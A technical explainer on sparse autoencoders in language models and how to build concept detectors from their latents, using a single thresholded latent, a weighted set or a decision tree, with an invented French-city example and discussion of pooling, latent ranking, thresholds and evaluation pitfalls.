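# Representing a concept with sparse autoencoder features: one feature, a weighted set or a decision tree

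## Sparse autoencoder latents and three ways to represent a concept with them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal numbers of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each list of internal numbers as a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero. Each entry in the longer list is called a latent, or in many papers a feature. Researchers are interested in latents because a single one often has an obvious meaning. For example, one latent is above zero on apostrophes and zero almost everywhere else.

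An SAE often has no single latent that matches a concept such as French cities. Instead, it has several that each activate on only part of the concept or also activate on text outside it. Someone who wants to find texts about French cities can then settle for the best single latent, take a weighted sum of several, or arrange a few threshold tests into a small decision tree.

### From activation vectors to latents

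A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a list of $D$ numbers for each token, called the token's activation vector, $x$. Later layers work from these vectors, so the vectors must contain whatever the earlier layers extracted from the text.

Looking for a concept in one entry of the vector, a neuron, mostly fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of very small networks and artificial data. A network can represent more properties than it has dimensions if each property has its own direction and the directions overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the vector as a sum, $x = \sum_i f_i w_i$, where $f_i$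 is the strength of property $i$ in the input and $w_i$ is its direction.

An example with three properties and two neurons shows the effect. Suppose "is in French" has the direction (1, 0), "mentions a dog" (−0.5, 0.87) and "contains computer code" (−0.5, −0.87), so that the directions are 120 degrees apart. A text with one of these properties at strength 2 then has the activation vector (2, 0) if it is in French, (−1, 1.73) if it mentions a dog and (−1, −1.73) if it contains code. The first neuron's activation changes for all three properties and the second's for two of them, so neither neuron corresponds to a single property. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that nothing forces the directions learned in training to line up with the neuron axes set by the architecture.

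The information is still there. Projecting the French text's vector onto the three directions gives 2, −1 and −1, and replacing the negative numbers with zero gives the correct strengths of 2, 0 and 0. The projections become inaccurate when two properties occur together. A French text that mentions a dog, with each property at strength 2, has the vector (1, 1.73), and its projections are 1, 1 and −2, so both properties appear at half their true strength. This is called interference, and because of it the scheme is worthwhile only if properties are sparse, meaning that few of them are present in any one input. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a network had to fit five properties into two dimensions. When the properties were present most of the time, it kept the two most important and dropped the other three. Sparsity led such networks to represent more properties than they had dimensions.

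The step that replaces negative numbers with zero can greatly improve how well a decoder recovers sparse properties. Shi and colleagues work through the case of two such properties in a single dimension. As the properties become rarer, a decoder with this step recovers both almost perfectly, while the best linear decoder leaves half the variance of each unexplained. They also note that polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, when perfectly separate directions are rotated away from the neuron axes. In both cases, the useful directions differ from the neuron axes and have to be found.

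An SAE is one method of finding them. The general problem has the name dictionary learning, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the archived version of a 2024 study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, describes it as explaining many dense vectors by sparse combinations of unknown ones. The SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

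The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has $M$ rows, one per latent, with $M$ much larger than $D$. Row $i$ gives the vector $x$ a score for latent $i$, the bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts that score, and the function $\sigma$ sets most scores to zero. What remains is $z_i$, the activation of latent $i$. The latent fires when $z_i$ is above zero, or above some other threshold that the researcher states. The decoder then rebuilds the input. It multiplies each $z_i$ by column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, the latent's decoder direction $d_i$, and adds the results, so that $\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$. In the two-dimensional example the rows of the encoder and the columns of the decoder would both be the three directions, with all biases at zero. (Some papers subtract a bias from $x$ before encoding. That comes to the same thing with a different $b_{\text{enc}}$.)

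A latent's encoder row and bias determine when it fires, and its decoder direction is what it adds to the reconstruction when it does. Detecting a concept uses the encoder, while the decoder direction matters for changing the model's behaviour.

Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to make the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ small while keeping $z$ sparse. There are two common ways to make $z$ sparse. In a ReLU SAE, $\sigma$ replaces negative scores with zero, and the training loss includes a penalty $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$, which is the sum of all activations times a constant. A larger $\lambda$ produces more zeros. In a Top-K SAE, $\sigma$ keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs no penalty. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies SAEs to vectors that describe map pixels, and its reference SAEs have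 1,024 latents with $k = 16$. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares SAEs with between 4,000 and 128,000 latents across several language models.

The meaning of a zero activation depends on the choice of $\sigma$. In a ReLU SAE, whether a latent fires depends only on its own score. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and Lee, 2026) points out that in a Top-K SAE, a latent with a positive score can still be set to zero because $k$ others scored higher. A zero in a Top-K SAE may therefore mean that the pattern is absent, or only that other latents had higher scores.

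### A latent is not yet a concept

An SAE trains on activation vectors without labels, and its loss contains no term for French cities, dogs or any other human concept. Training finds $M$ directions that give a low loss for sparse reconstruction. Whether a given latent matches a human concept has to be tested separately.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish features from concepts. A feature (their word for a latent) is a number, and a concept is a quality that an input has or lacks. A feature is interpretable when its values track the presence or absence of a single concept. They specify concepts with descriptions in ordinary language. Zhang, Lin and Lee use no description and treat a concept as a set of examples, so "about a French city" is the set of texts that people would give that label.

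Treating a concept as a set of texts is convenient for building a detector, because one can compare the texts that have the label with the texts on which the latent fires. But the data can't be used to distinguish two descriptions that pick out the same texts. For example, if the texts about French cities in a collection are also the ones that contain French street addresses, "about a French city" and "contains a French street address" are indistinguishable until someone adds a text that fits only one description.

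A monosemantic latent responds to one concept and nothing else. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early SAE study, describes a latent that activates mostly on apostrophes, and more consistently so at higher activation levels. By contrast, the single dimension of the raw activation vector that best tracked apostrophes carried different information at different levels. The sparsity constraint encourages monosemantic latents because only a few latents may fire on any input, so training favours latents that each specialise in a recurring pattern. It doesn't guarantee them, and trained SAEs contain plenty of latents that fire on unrelated things.

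Monosemanticity is only half of what a detector needs. Zhang and Wang split the ideal of a one-to-one match into two conditions: each latent stands for one concept (monosemanticity), and each concept has one latent. The apostrophe study shows how the first can hold without the second. It also found two other apostrophe latents, one for contexts like "I'll" and "they'll" and another for contexts like "don't" and "won't". Each can be perfectly monosemantic, but someone who used the "don't" latent to detect apostrophes would still miss most of them.

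Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, measured the two conditions separately. They generated sentences from a grammar, so that they knew each sentence's voice, tense, sentiment and domain, and fed them to two fairly small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most latents were informative about only one of the four concepts. But each concept was spread over many latents, and a simple classifier generally kept improving until it used about 10 of them. So even when latents are specific to one concept, there may be no single latent that captures it. The test covered only four concepts in generated sentences, and the figure of 10 may not hold for other data.

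Researchers also disagree about what "monosemantic" means. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* finds five criteria in use: firing on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detecting a concept, having a short description, playing a single causal role in the model, and resisting further division. A latent can meet one criterion and fail another. The paper argues that only the last two define monosemanticity. The latent must correspond to a single variable that matters causally in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation. On this account, a match between a latent's firing and people's labels is at best evidence of monosemanticity. That seems right for claims about how a model works, but someone who only wants to sort texts needs the latent to match the labels and can set aside its causal role.

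Whether a unit counts as polysemantic also depends on the list of concepts one starts with. Zhang and colleagues cite Cammarata's argument that a well-known neuron in an image model, which responds to both cats and cars, detects a shape the two share. On that reading, the neuron is polysemantic only if the list leaves out the shape.

### Three decision rules

An SAE computes latent activations for each token, but "about a French city" is a property of a whole text. Each latent's activations must therefore be pooled across the text's tokens, for instance by taking the highest one. In the rules below, $z_i$ is the pooled activation of latent $i$ for a given text.

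The simplest rule uses one latent and labels a text positive when

$$z_i > t.$$

Building it means choosing which latent $i$ to use and where to put the threshold $t$.

A weighted set draws on a chosen group $S$ of latents. The rule labels a text positive when

$$w \cdot z_S + b > 0,$$

where $z_S$ is the list of activations of the latents in $S$, $w$ holds one weight for each, and $b$ is a constant. A latent with a positive weight counts towards the concept and one with a negative weight counts against it. The amounts matter: a strong activation on one latent can make up for silence on another. With a single latent in $S$, a weight of 1 and $b = -t$, this is the one-latent rule again.

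A decision tree applies threshold tests in sequence, and the outcome of each test determines what happens next. Suppose the concept is "the text is a dessert recipe" and an SAE has one latent for cooking and another for sweet food. A tree could first test whether the cooking latent is above 0.5. If it is not, the tree classifies the text as negative. If it is, the tree tests whether the sweet-food latent is above 1.2 and classifies the text as positive only if that is also true. The depth of a tree is the largest number of tests that any text goes through, which is two in this example. A tree of depth $d$ can contain up to $2^d - 1$ tests. Unlike a weighted sum, a tree ignores how far an activation is from a threshold. A tree of depth one uses a single latent and a single threshold.

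Weighted sets of latents and shallow trees can both pick out any set of texts that a single latent can, and each can also pick out some that the other cannot.

### What "represents" can mean

Papers often say that a latent represents a concept, but this can mean claims of very different strength. Zhang, Lin and Lee define three grades, detection, separation and approximation, for rules of the form "all latents in this group fire", where a group can be a single latent. The definitions depend only on which inputs a rule accepts, so they also apply to weighted sets and trees. Let $C$ be the set of inputs that belong to the concept and $R$ the set of inputs that the rule accepts.

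Detection requires only that the rule accept every example of the concept, or $\mu(C \setminus R) = 0$, where $\mu$ measures shares of the observed data and $C \setminus R$ is the part of $C$ outside $R$. This is a very weak requirement because it allows any number of false alarms. For example, a latent that fires on every text detects every concept.

Separation adds that the rule must reject everything else in the observed data. Real rules fall short of this, and the shortfall has two parts:

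$$e_{\text{sep}} = \mu(C \setminus R) + \mu(R \setminus C).$$

Zhang and colleagues call the first term the missing error and the second the contamination error. A latent for "Lyon" used to detect French cities would have a large missing error and a very small contamination error. A latent for "Europe" might have the reverse.

Approximation requires the same agreement everywhere in activation space, including regions that contain no observed inputs. In the formula, a measure over the whole space replaces $\mu$. This is harder because a ReLU latent fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary, however far away. If all of the concept's data and no other data lie on that side, the latent separates the concept perfectly, but it will also fire on any new input that lands there. In an experiment with two-dimensional artificial clusters, Zhang and colleagues found a concept for which a single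 latent reached an F1 score of 1.0 on separation (F1 is a measure of accuracy that equals 1 when a rule produces no false positives or false negatives). On approximation, the best group of latents they show for the same concept reached 0.93.

These grades can be used to judge what a piece of evidence supports. Testing a rule on new texts from the same source as the training texts provides evidence about separation, but little about approximation. A list of the texts on which a latent fires most strongly is a very common kind of evidence, but it does not establish even detection. If all the listed texts are about French cities, contamination is low among the highest activations, but the list doesn't show how many other texts about French cities the latent failed to fire on.

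### The French-city example

A small invented example compares the rules on the same data. The concept is "the text is about a French city". There are 100 positive texts, which people have labelled as about a French city, and 100 negative ones. Three of the SAE's latents look relevant. Their names, France, Paris and cities, are summaries somebody wrote after looking at the texts on which they fire. The table records only whether each latent fires somewhere in a text, not how strongly.

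| Latents that fire | Positive texts | Negative texts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Paris only | 40 | 2 |
| France and cities | 48 | 3 |
| France only | 4 | 35 |
| cities only | 3 | 40 |
| none of the three | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Three latents allow eight combinations. The three missing from the table (Paris with France, Paris with cities, and all three together) never occur in these 200 texts.

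Most rows are easy to illustrate. A text about the harbour of Marseille activates both the France and cities latents, an article on French pension law activates only the France latent, and one about traffic in Lagos activates only the cities latent. The few negatives in the top two rows could be a text about Paris, Texas, or one about a French tourist in Rome. The first row is odd because the texts about Paris activate neither the France latent nor the cities latent, even though Paris is a French city. This is feature absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of more general ones on the cases it covers.

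## Preparing labelled examples and shortlisting latents

The French-city example began with 200 labelled texts and three promising latents. In practice, the builder has to produce both, using the same steps for a single latent, a weighted set or a decision tree. The builder first defines the concept, collects texts with and without it, and splits them into sets. The builder then runs the texts through the model and the SAE, pools each latent's activations over the tokens of each text, and narrows tens of thousands of latents down to a shortlist.

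### The concept and its contrast

The definition of a concept has to specify how broad the concept is. For example, "about a French city" might or might not include a list of airports that mentions Nice, a match report on Marseille's football club, or a history of a town of 9,000 people. Labellers need a rule for such cases before anyone looks at the latents, because a definition adjusted to fit a latent will match it regardless of what the SAE has learned.

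The negative texts matter as much as the positive ones, because the procedures for choosing latents pick up any difference between the two groups. If the positives come from travel guides and the negatives from court judgments, a latent for travel writing will look like an excellent detector of French cities. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which compares SAE-based and dense probes on 113 datasets, reports a similar problem. One latent identified each of three news topics with an AUC of about 0.99. The same latent scored 1.000 on a dataset labelled by whether the text was short, and the paper attributes its success on the news topics to text length.

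Good negatives therefore match the positives in length, source, format and style, and lack only the concept. For French cities, they would include guidebook pages on German cities, articles on French rivers and a few texts about Paris, Texas. Researchers call these hard negatives. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) count tests with hard negatives and counterexamples as stronger evidence for a latent's description than tests on unseen examples alone. One easy way to make a hard negative is to replace "Lyon" with "Hamburg" in a positive text and remove details that no longer fit, such as mentions of the Rhône. A collection also needs ordinary negatives, since they will make up most of the text a detector is used on.

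Labels can be wrong too. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a latent for ungrammatical text often fired on sentences that CoLA, a standard grammar dataset, labels as correct, such as "He will can go". They had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. Language models also make mistakes, so the true error rate may be lower. It is still worth rereading a sample of a latent's apparent errors before rejecting it.

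### Training, validation and test sets

The builder uses the training set to shortlist latents and fit the rule, and the validation set to choose settings such as the layer, the pooling method and the number of latents. The test set gives a final score once all of these are fixed. Copies and near-copies of a text must go into the same set, as must passages from the same article. Otherwise a rule can score well on the test set because it was fitted to much the same texts.

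*AbsTopK* (2025), which proposes a new type of SAE, used 4,000 training and 1,000 test texts for each of its 35 classification tasks. With less data, a fixed validation set becomes too small to be reliable. Kantamneni and colleagues held out 20% of the training data for validation when they had more than 128 examples. With 13 to 128, they split the data into six parts and validated on each part in turn. With 4 to 12, they repeatedly held out two examples for validation.

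### Running the model and the SAE

The texts have to be in a format that both the model and the SAE were trained on. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Anthropic, October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about bioweapons. They found that chat tags, which mark whether the human or the assistant is speaking, made a significant difference. The SAE's training texts and the classifier's texts both needed the tags if the model's training data had them, and had to omit them otherwise. Dense probes also needed consistent tags. Training the SAE on extra biology text further improved results on every dataset except the one of human-written prompts.

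The note describes its results as preliminary, and the models it used (an 18-layer research model and Claude 3 Sonnet) are now old. The advice on tags is still sensible because an SAE learns to reconstruct the activation vectors in its training data, and the same sentence produces different vectors with and without tags.

A middle layer is a reasonable starting point. Dense probes in Kantamneni and colleagues' study did best at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and, by a small margin, at the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

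### Pooling over tokens

Suppose a latent has activations of 0, 0, 3, 0 and 1 on the five tokens of a text. Last-token pooling gives 1, mean pooling gives 0.8 and maximum pooling gives 3. Some studies use the sum, which is 4 here.

Last-token pooling can work because a language model's vector for a token may contain information from all the tokens before it. But the model uses the final vector to predict what comes next, so that vector may contain little information about, for example, a city discussed three paragraphs earlier. Mean pooling covers the whole text but dilutes brief signals. A latent that fires once at strength 10 in 500 tokens gets a pooled value of 0.02.

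Maximum pooling preserves a brief signal, but it also preserves accidental activations. If a latent fires by mistake on one token in 1,000, independently of the others, it will fire somewhere in about 10% of 100-token texts and 63% of 1,000-token texts. If the positive and negative examples differ in length, an irrelevant latent can therefore look informative.

The first token can also cause problems. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studies a few extremely large values in activation vectors. In Llama models, these values are concentrated at the marker that begins a text, and some latents fire almost exclusively there. Because nothing precedes the marker, its activations are the same for every text, so a latent that fires strongly on it can have the same maximum in every text. Leaving the first token out of the pooling avoids this, but it would not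 be enough in Qwen-2.5-7B, where a single direction still accounted for 99.7% of the variance after Delisle and Tan excluded the first position.

Studies that compared pooling methods disagree about which is best. Bricken and colleagues found that maximum pooling did better on synthetic prompts and last-token pooling did better on prompts written by people. They weren't sure why, but maximum pooling gave the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt, so the classifier may have overfitted to the synthetic data, which also contained spurious correlations. In Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments, last-token SAE probes beat last-token dense probes on 2.2% of datasets. SAE probes with maximum pooling beat them on 19.6%, but this advantage shrank when the dense probes could also use every token.

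*AbsTopK* reports that mean pooling worked slightly better than maximum pooling. *Latent Terms* (2026), a study of document search, found that the sum was consistently a little better than the maximum, and suggests that the maximum discards evidence from repeated weaker firings. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compared texts that differed in script, wording, language or meaning. On Gemma-3-27B, only last-token pooling cleanly separated these conditions from their baselines. The paper's measure was near 1.0 throughout with maximum pooling and varied erratically between layers with mean pooling.

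These studies differ in task, model and SAE, so they do not show which method is best in general. The builder can try all three and compare them on the validation set, as long as its texts resemble those the detector will be used on. In Bricken and colleagues' study, maximum pooling would have scored better on a validation set of synthetic prompts, but it was the worse choice for prompts written by people.

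A concept that applies to single words needs no pooling over the text. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) uses the latents at the word's token, or at its first token if the word has several.

### Binarised activations

After pooling, the builder can keep each latent's strength or reduce it to a yes or no. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for reducing it in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They used Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and a version of the larger one trained to follow instructions. For an early, a middle and a late layer of each model, they used public SAEs in two sizes. The smaller size had about 16,000 latents, and the larger had 65,000 for the 2-billion-parameter model and 131,000 for the other two. Their text tasks included detecting toxic messages in five languages, detecting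 jailbreak attempts and unsafe instructions, and sorting banking queries into 77 types.

They summed each latent's activations over the text and binarised the sum, setting it to 1 if it was above 1 and to 0 otherwise. They then trained a logistic regression on all the latents, with no shortlist. Its macro F1 (the F1 score for each class, averaged with equal weight) was above 0.8, which beat both a classifier based on word counts and a dense probe on the last token. Middle layers did slightly better than early or late ones, and the larger models averaged above 0.85. Without binarisation, keeping only the 20 or 50 strongest latents at each token did slightly better in some settings but took more computation. Wider SAEs scored lower in every configuration, and the drop was largest without binarisation.

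The comparison is uneven because the SAE classifier had information from every token, while the dense probe had only the last. Even so, the SAE classifier's advantage is not consistent. In one set of twelve comparisons on multilingual toxicity, it was ahead in seven, behind in four and level in one, and the gap was never more than 0.014. Gallifant and colleagues also found that toxicity classifiers trained on English lost 15–20% of their F1 score on other languages. In another of their tests, latents from the smallest model were nearly as good as the instruction-trained model's own latents at predicting whether that model would answer a question correctly. Their preliminary test on images suggested that SAEs trained on text could help classify images too.

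Kantamneni and colleagues tested binarisation with the same threshold of 1 and concluded that it did not significantly help. In their detailed results, it did worse than keeping the activation strengths. But they applied the threshold to each latent's maximum activation instead of its sum, which can change the result. For example, a latent with an activation of 0.3 on each of four tokens becomes 1 if the threshold is applied to its sum of 1.2, but 0 if it is applied to its maximum of 0.3. They also used a shortlist of 128 latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that explaining the wider disagreement between the two studies would require using the same model, data, latent selection and classifier in both.

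A threshold of 1 also isn't comparable across SAEs, because rescaling the decoder directions changes the size of the activations. Anyone who binarises activations should choose the threshold on the validation set and use the same set to check whether keeping the activation strengths works better.

### Ranking the latents

The most common way to make a shortlist is to rank latents by mean difference. For each latent $i$, the builder averages the pooled activation over the positive training texts, which gives $m_i^{+}$, and over the negative ones, which gives $m_i^{-}$. The latent's score is the size of the gap between the two averages:

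$$d_i = \lvert m_i^{+} - m_i^{-} \rvert.$$

The builder keeps the $k$ latents with the highest scores. This takes one pass over the data, but it favours latents with large activations. A latent that averages 60 on positives and 50 on negatives, with wide variation in both groups, outranks one that is always 2 on positives and 0 on negatives. For the concept "contains the phrase 'living room'", the top eight latents in Kantamneni and colleagues' ranking included one for living rooms, with a validation AUC of 1.0, and one whose automatically written description was about travel and tourism, with an AUC of 0.67.

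Single-latent AUC avoids the problem of scale because it depends only on how a latent's activations rank the texts. But it gives low scores to narrow latents. A latent that fires on a fifth of the positives and no negatives has an AUC of only 0.6. Kantamneni and colleagues combined the two methods to find the best single latent. They took the top 128 latents by mean difference, then tested a one-latent probe on each.

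A third option is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the latent's value reduces uncertainty about the label $y$:

$$I(z_i; y) = \sum_{z,\,y} p(z,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(z,y)}{p(z)\,p(y)}.$$

It can detect a latent that is informative only at intermediate strengths, which the other two may miss. The builder has to divide the activations into ranges first, and the estimate is unreliable with few texts.

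A shortlist applies only to the SAE that produced it. In five models, Delisle and Tan found that only 47–63% of latents had a close counterpart when they trained the SAE again from a different random start.

### Keeping the test data out of the ranking

With enough latents, some will match the labels by chance. If 16,000 latents contained only random numbers, the best of them would have an AUC of about 0.73 on 50 positive and 50 negative texts, but about 0.5 on new texts. If the builder ranks latents on all the data and splits it afterwards, the ranking will favour latents that match the test texts by chance, and the test score will be too high. For the same reason, anyone who uses cross-validation has to repeat the ranking in each round, without the held-out part.

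The problem also affects decisions that seem minor. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge a slight leak of this kind, because they used test scores to choose the SAEs and the number of latents to keep. They relied on trends across many datasets, which limits its effect.

### Latents that help only in combination

All three rankings score each latent by itself, so they can miss a useful combination of latents, as the French-city texts show. In the table below, a latent counts as 1 if it fires and 0 if it does not. The last row treats "France and cities both fire" as a single latent.

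| Test | Positives | Negatives | Mean difference | AUC | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Paris fires | 40 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| France fires | 52 | 38 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| cities fires | 51 | 43 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.005 |
| France and cities both fire | 48 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.22 |

The France and cities latents look nearly useless individually, but together they do better than the Paris latent. In a real SAE, dozens of latents for particular French cities or for travel writing could score above 0.14, which would leave the France and cities latents off a short list. A weighted set or tree built from that list could not combine the two.

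Gallifant and colleagues compared the 20 latents with the highest mean differences against the 20 that mattered most to a classifier trained on all latents. The overlap between the two lists disappeared as the training data grew. The shortlist was not necessarily worse. In one late-layer test of the instruction-trained model, 50 shortlisted latents reached a macro F1 of 0.77, compared with 0.751 for the full set.

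The simplest precaution is to shortlist a few hundred latents instead of 20. Another is to rank in rounds. After choosing the Paris latent, the builder sets aside the 42 texts on which it fires and ranks the remaining latents on the other 158. The France latent fires on 52 of the 60 remaining positives and 38 of the 98 remaining negatives, so its mean difference rises from 0.14 to 0.48. The difference for the cities latent rises from 0.08 to 0.41. Ranking in rounds can still miss a pair of latents if neither is informative on its own in any round. Finding such pairs requires testing them directly, which is practical for 300 latents (about 45,000 pairs) but not for 131,000 (more than 8 billion).

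## Representing a concept with one latent

A single latent with a threshold takes the least work to build of the three representations. It is also the easiest to check, because a person can read the texts on which the latent fires and see what they have in common. The builder scores each shortlisted latent on the training texts, picks a threshold for the best one on the validation texts, and measures precision, recall and AUC on the test texts. Precision is the share of accepted texts that belong to the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's texts that the rule accepts. The builder then reads a sample of the texts on which the latent fires and a sample of the concept's texts that it misses.

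### Scoring each latent

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, introduced this search as a way of judging whole SAEs. They collected 61 datasets with yes-or-no labels for properties that a good SAE ought to have found, such as sentiment. For each dataset they fitted a separate logistic regression to every latent and recorded the lowest loss that any latent achieved:

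$$\min_{i,\,w,\,b}\ \mathbb{E}\left[-y\log p_i-(1-y)\log(1-p_i)\right],\qquad p_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(wz_i+b)}}.$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one, and $p_i$ is the probability of a positive label that the regression assigns using latent $i$ alone. Gao and colleagues adapted this test from earlier work on single neurons. SAEs with more latents generally scored better. Scores for GPT-4 SAEs also improved during training, although training used no labels. They note that the test takes little compute but relies on strong assumptions about which concepts are natural. A poor score may mean that the SAE is bad, or that the model never separated the concept from similar concepts.

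Someone building a detector can use the winning latent $i$. If $w$ is positive, the fit also suggests a threshold of $z_i = -b/w$, above which $p_i$ exceeds one half.

The weight $w$ can also be negative. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, the task is to classify whether a historical figure is male. The best latent has an AUC of 0.892 and the description "references to female individuals", so the rule accepts a text when the latent is low. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which looks for butterfly traits in image SAEs, scores latents by *selectivity*, defined as $2\,\lvert \text{AUC} - 0.5\rvert$. This score treats both directions alike. A rule that accepts texts with low activation needs some caution, because outside a collection of historical figures, most texts contain no reference to women and are not about men either.

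*MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts from activations, scores every latent in the SAE by how well it separates positives from negatives. AUC is a common choice for this, but most latents are zero on most texts, so the result depends heavily on how the calculation treats ties. *PEAK* (2026), a study of erasing concepts from image generators, counts a tie as half a win:

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_{p,\,n}\left[\mathbb{1}(z_p>z_n)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}(z_p=z_n)\right],$$

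where $p$ runs over the $n_+$ positive texts, $n$ runs over the $n_-$ negative ones, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In the French-city example, there are 10,000 pairs of a positive and a negative text. If firing counts as 1 and silence as 0, the Paris latent ranks 3,920 pairs correctly and 120 wrongly, and the other 5,960 are ties. The AUC is therefore 0.69. Code that treated ties as losses would report 0.39, and code that treated them as wins would report 0.99.

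### Choosing the threshold

Raising the threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall. Suppose the Paris latent fires on the two negatives with activations of 0.8 and 1.1, and three of the 40 positives it fires on have activations below 1.2. Raising $t$ from 0 to 1.2 removes both false positives and loses three true positives. Precision rises from 95% to 100%, and recall falls from 40% to 37%.

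Lowering the threshold to zero can raise recall to at most 40%, because the Paris latent has an activation of exactly zero on 60 of the 100 positives. Gao and colleagues avoided this limit by using each latent's score before the activation function sets it to zero. A threshold below zero can then accept texts on which the latent almost fired. But readers can no longer see everything the rule accepts by looking at the texts on which the latent fires, which removes much of the reason for using a single latent.

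Many studies choose a latent by F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches each concept to the latent with the highest F1. F1 can be misleading when half the texts are positive, as the last column of this table shows.

| Rule | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
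| Paris fires | 69% | 95% (40 of 42) | 40% | 0.56 |
| France fires | 57% | 58% (52 of 90) | 52% | 0.55 |
| cities fires | 54% | 54% (51 of 94) | 51% | 0.53 |
| accept every text | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0.67 |

Accepting every example gives a higher F1 than using any of the latents. It is safer to set a minimum precision and then, among the thresholds that meet it on the validation set, choose the one with the highest recall.

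The best latent depends on the purpose. Someone collecting clean examples of texts about French cities should use the Paris latent, because only 2 of the 42 texts it selects are wrong. (It will select almost nothing about Marseille, because the SAE has spread the concept over several latents.) Someone who mainly wants to avoid misses would prefer the France latent to the Paris latent, because it finds 12 more of the positives, though it also adds 36 false alarms. If a miss counts $c$ times as much as a false alarm, the weighted error is $60c + 2$ for Paris and $48c + 38$ for France, so France is better than Paris when $c$ is above 3. At $c = 3$, both latents have a weighted error of 182, while accepting every text has a weighted error of only 100, whatever the value of $c$. The France latent has the best recall of the three, but no value of $c$ makes it the best rule overall.

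Precision also depends on the balance of the data. Suppose only 1 text in 100 is about a French city, and the latents fire on the same shares of positives and negatives as before. Among 10,000 texts, the Paris latent fires on 40 positives and 198 negatives, so its precision is 17%. The France latent's precision is 1.4%. Recall and AUC stay the same, so readers who see only those two figures would miss the low precision.

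A test set of 200 texts also leaves a lot of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the Paris latent's recall runs from about 31% to 50%, and the interval for its precision runs from about 84% to 99%.

### Reading the hits and the misses

Kantamneni and colleagues' latent for ungrammatical text, number 369585 in an SAE with about a million latents, shows why it is useful to read a latent's errors as well as score it. Its AUC on CoLA is only 0.76, but reading its apparent errors revealed that some of CoLA's labels are wrong. Wrong labels don't explain all of the errors, though. The five sentences labelled correct that activate the latent most strongly include "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which is unusual but acceptable English. The latent may therefore respond to odd syntax in general, not only to ungrammatical sentences.

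They then compared a probe on this latent with a probe on 128 latents and a dense probe. They fitted all three to the original CoLA labels and tested them on labels corrected by a majority vote of three language models. The three were about equally accurate over the whole test set. On the sentences where the vote disagreed with CoLA, the single-latent probe was the most accurate, followed by the 128-latent probe, and the dense probe was much less accurate than either.

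A likely reason is that a rule with one weight and one threshold has little capacity to learn labelling mistakes. But the comparison favours weak classifiers, because a probe that reproduced CoLA's labels perfectly would get all of those sentences wrong, while a coin toss would get about half of them right. Since the three were about equal overall, the single latent must have done worse than the larger probes on the correctly labelled sentences. The result is better evidence that a single latent can help to find bad labels than that it is the better grammar detector.

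### Labels are a better guide than descriptions

Choosing a latent by its performance on labelled texts can work better than choosing it by its description. Public SAEs often come with a short automatic description of each latent, which users can search for a concept such as "French cities". *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from the descriptions themselves, so every concept had a latent whose description matched it exactly. A language model wrote the positive texts, as well as hard negatives that used related words in a different sense. The latents with matching descriptions had a mean AUC of 0.695, while those with the highest AUC on 144 labelled training texts per concept had a mean of 0.917.

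The setting should have favoured the descriptions, which makes the gap more convincing. But a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, so the 0.917 is less impressive. Many of the generated texts evidently differed in vocabulary, and some of the latents chosen by label may have responded to little besides those differences. Wu and colleagues also say the descriptions explain part of the SAEs' poor results, because they often name particular words and miss more abstract patterns.

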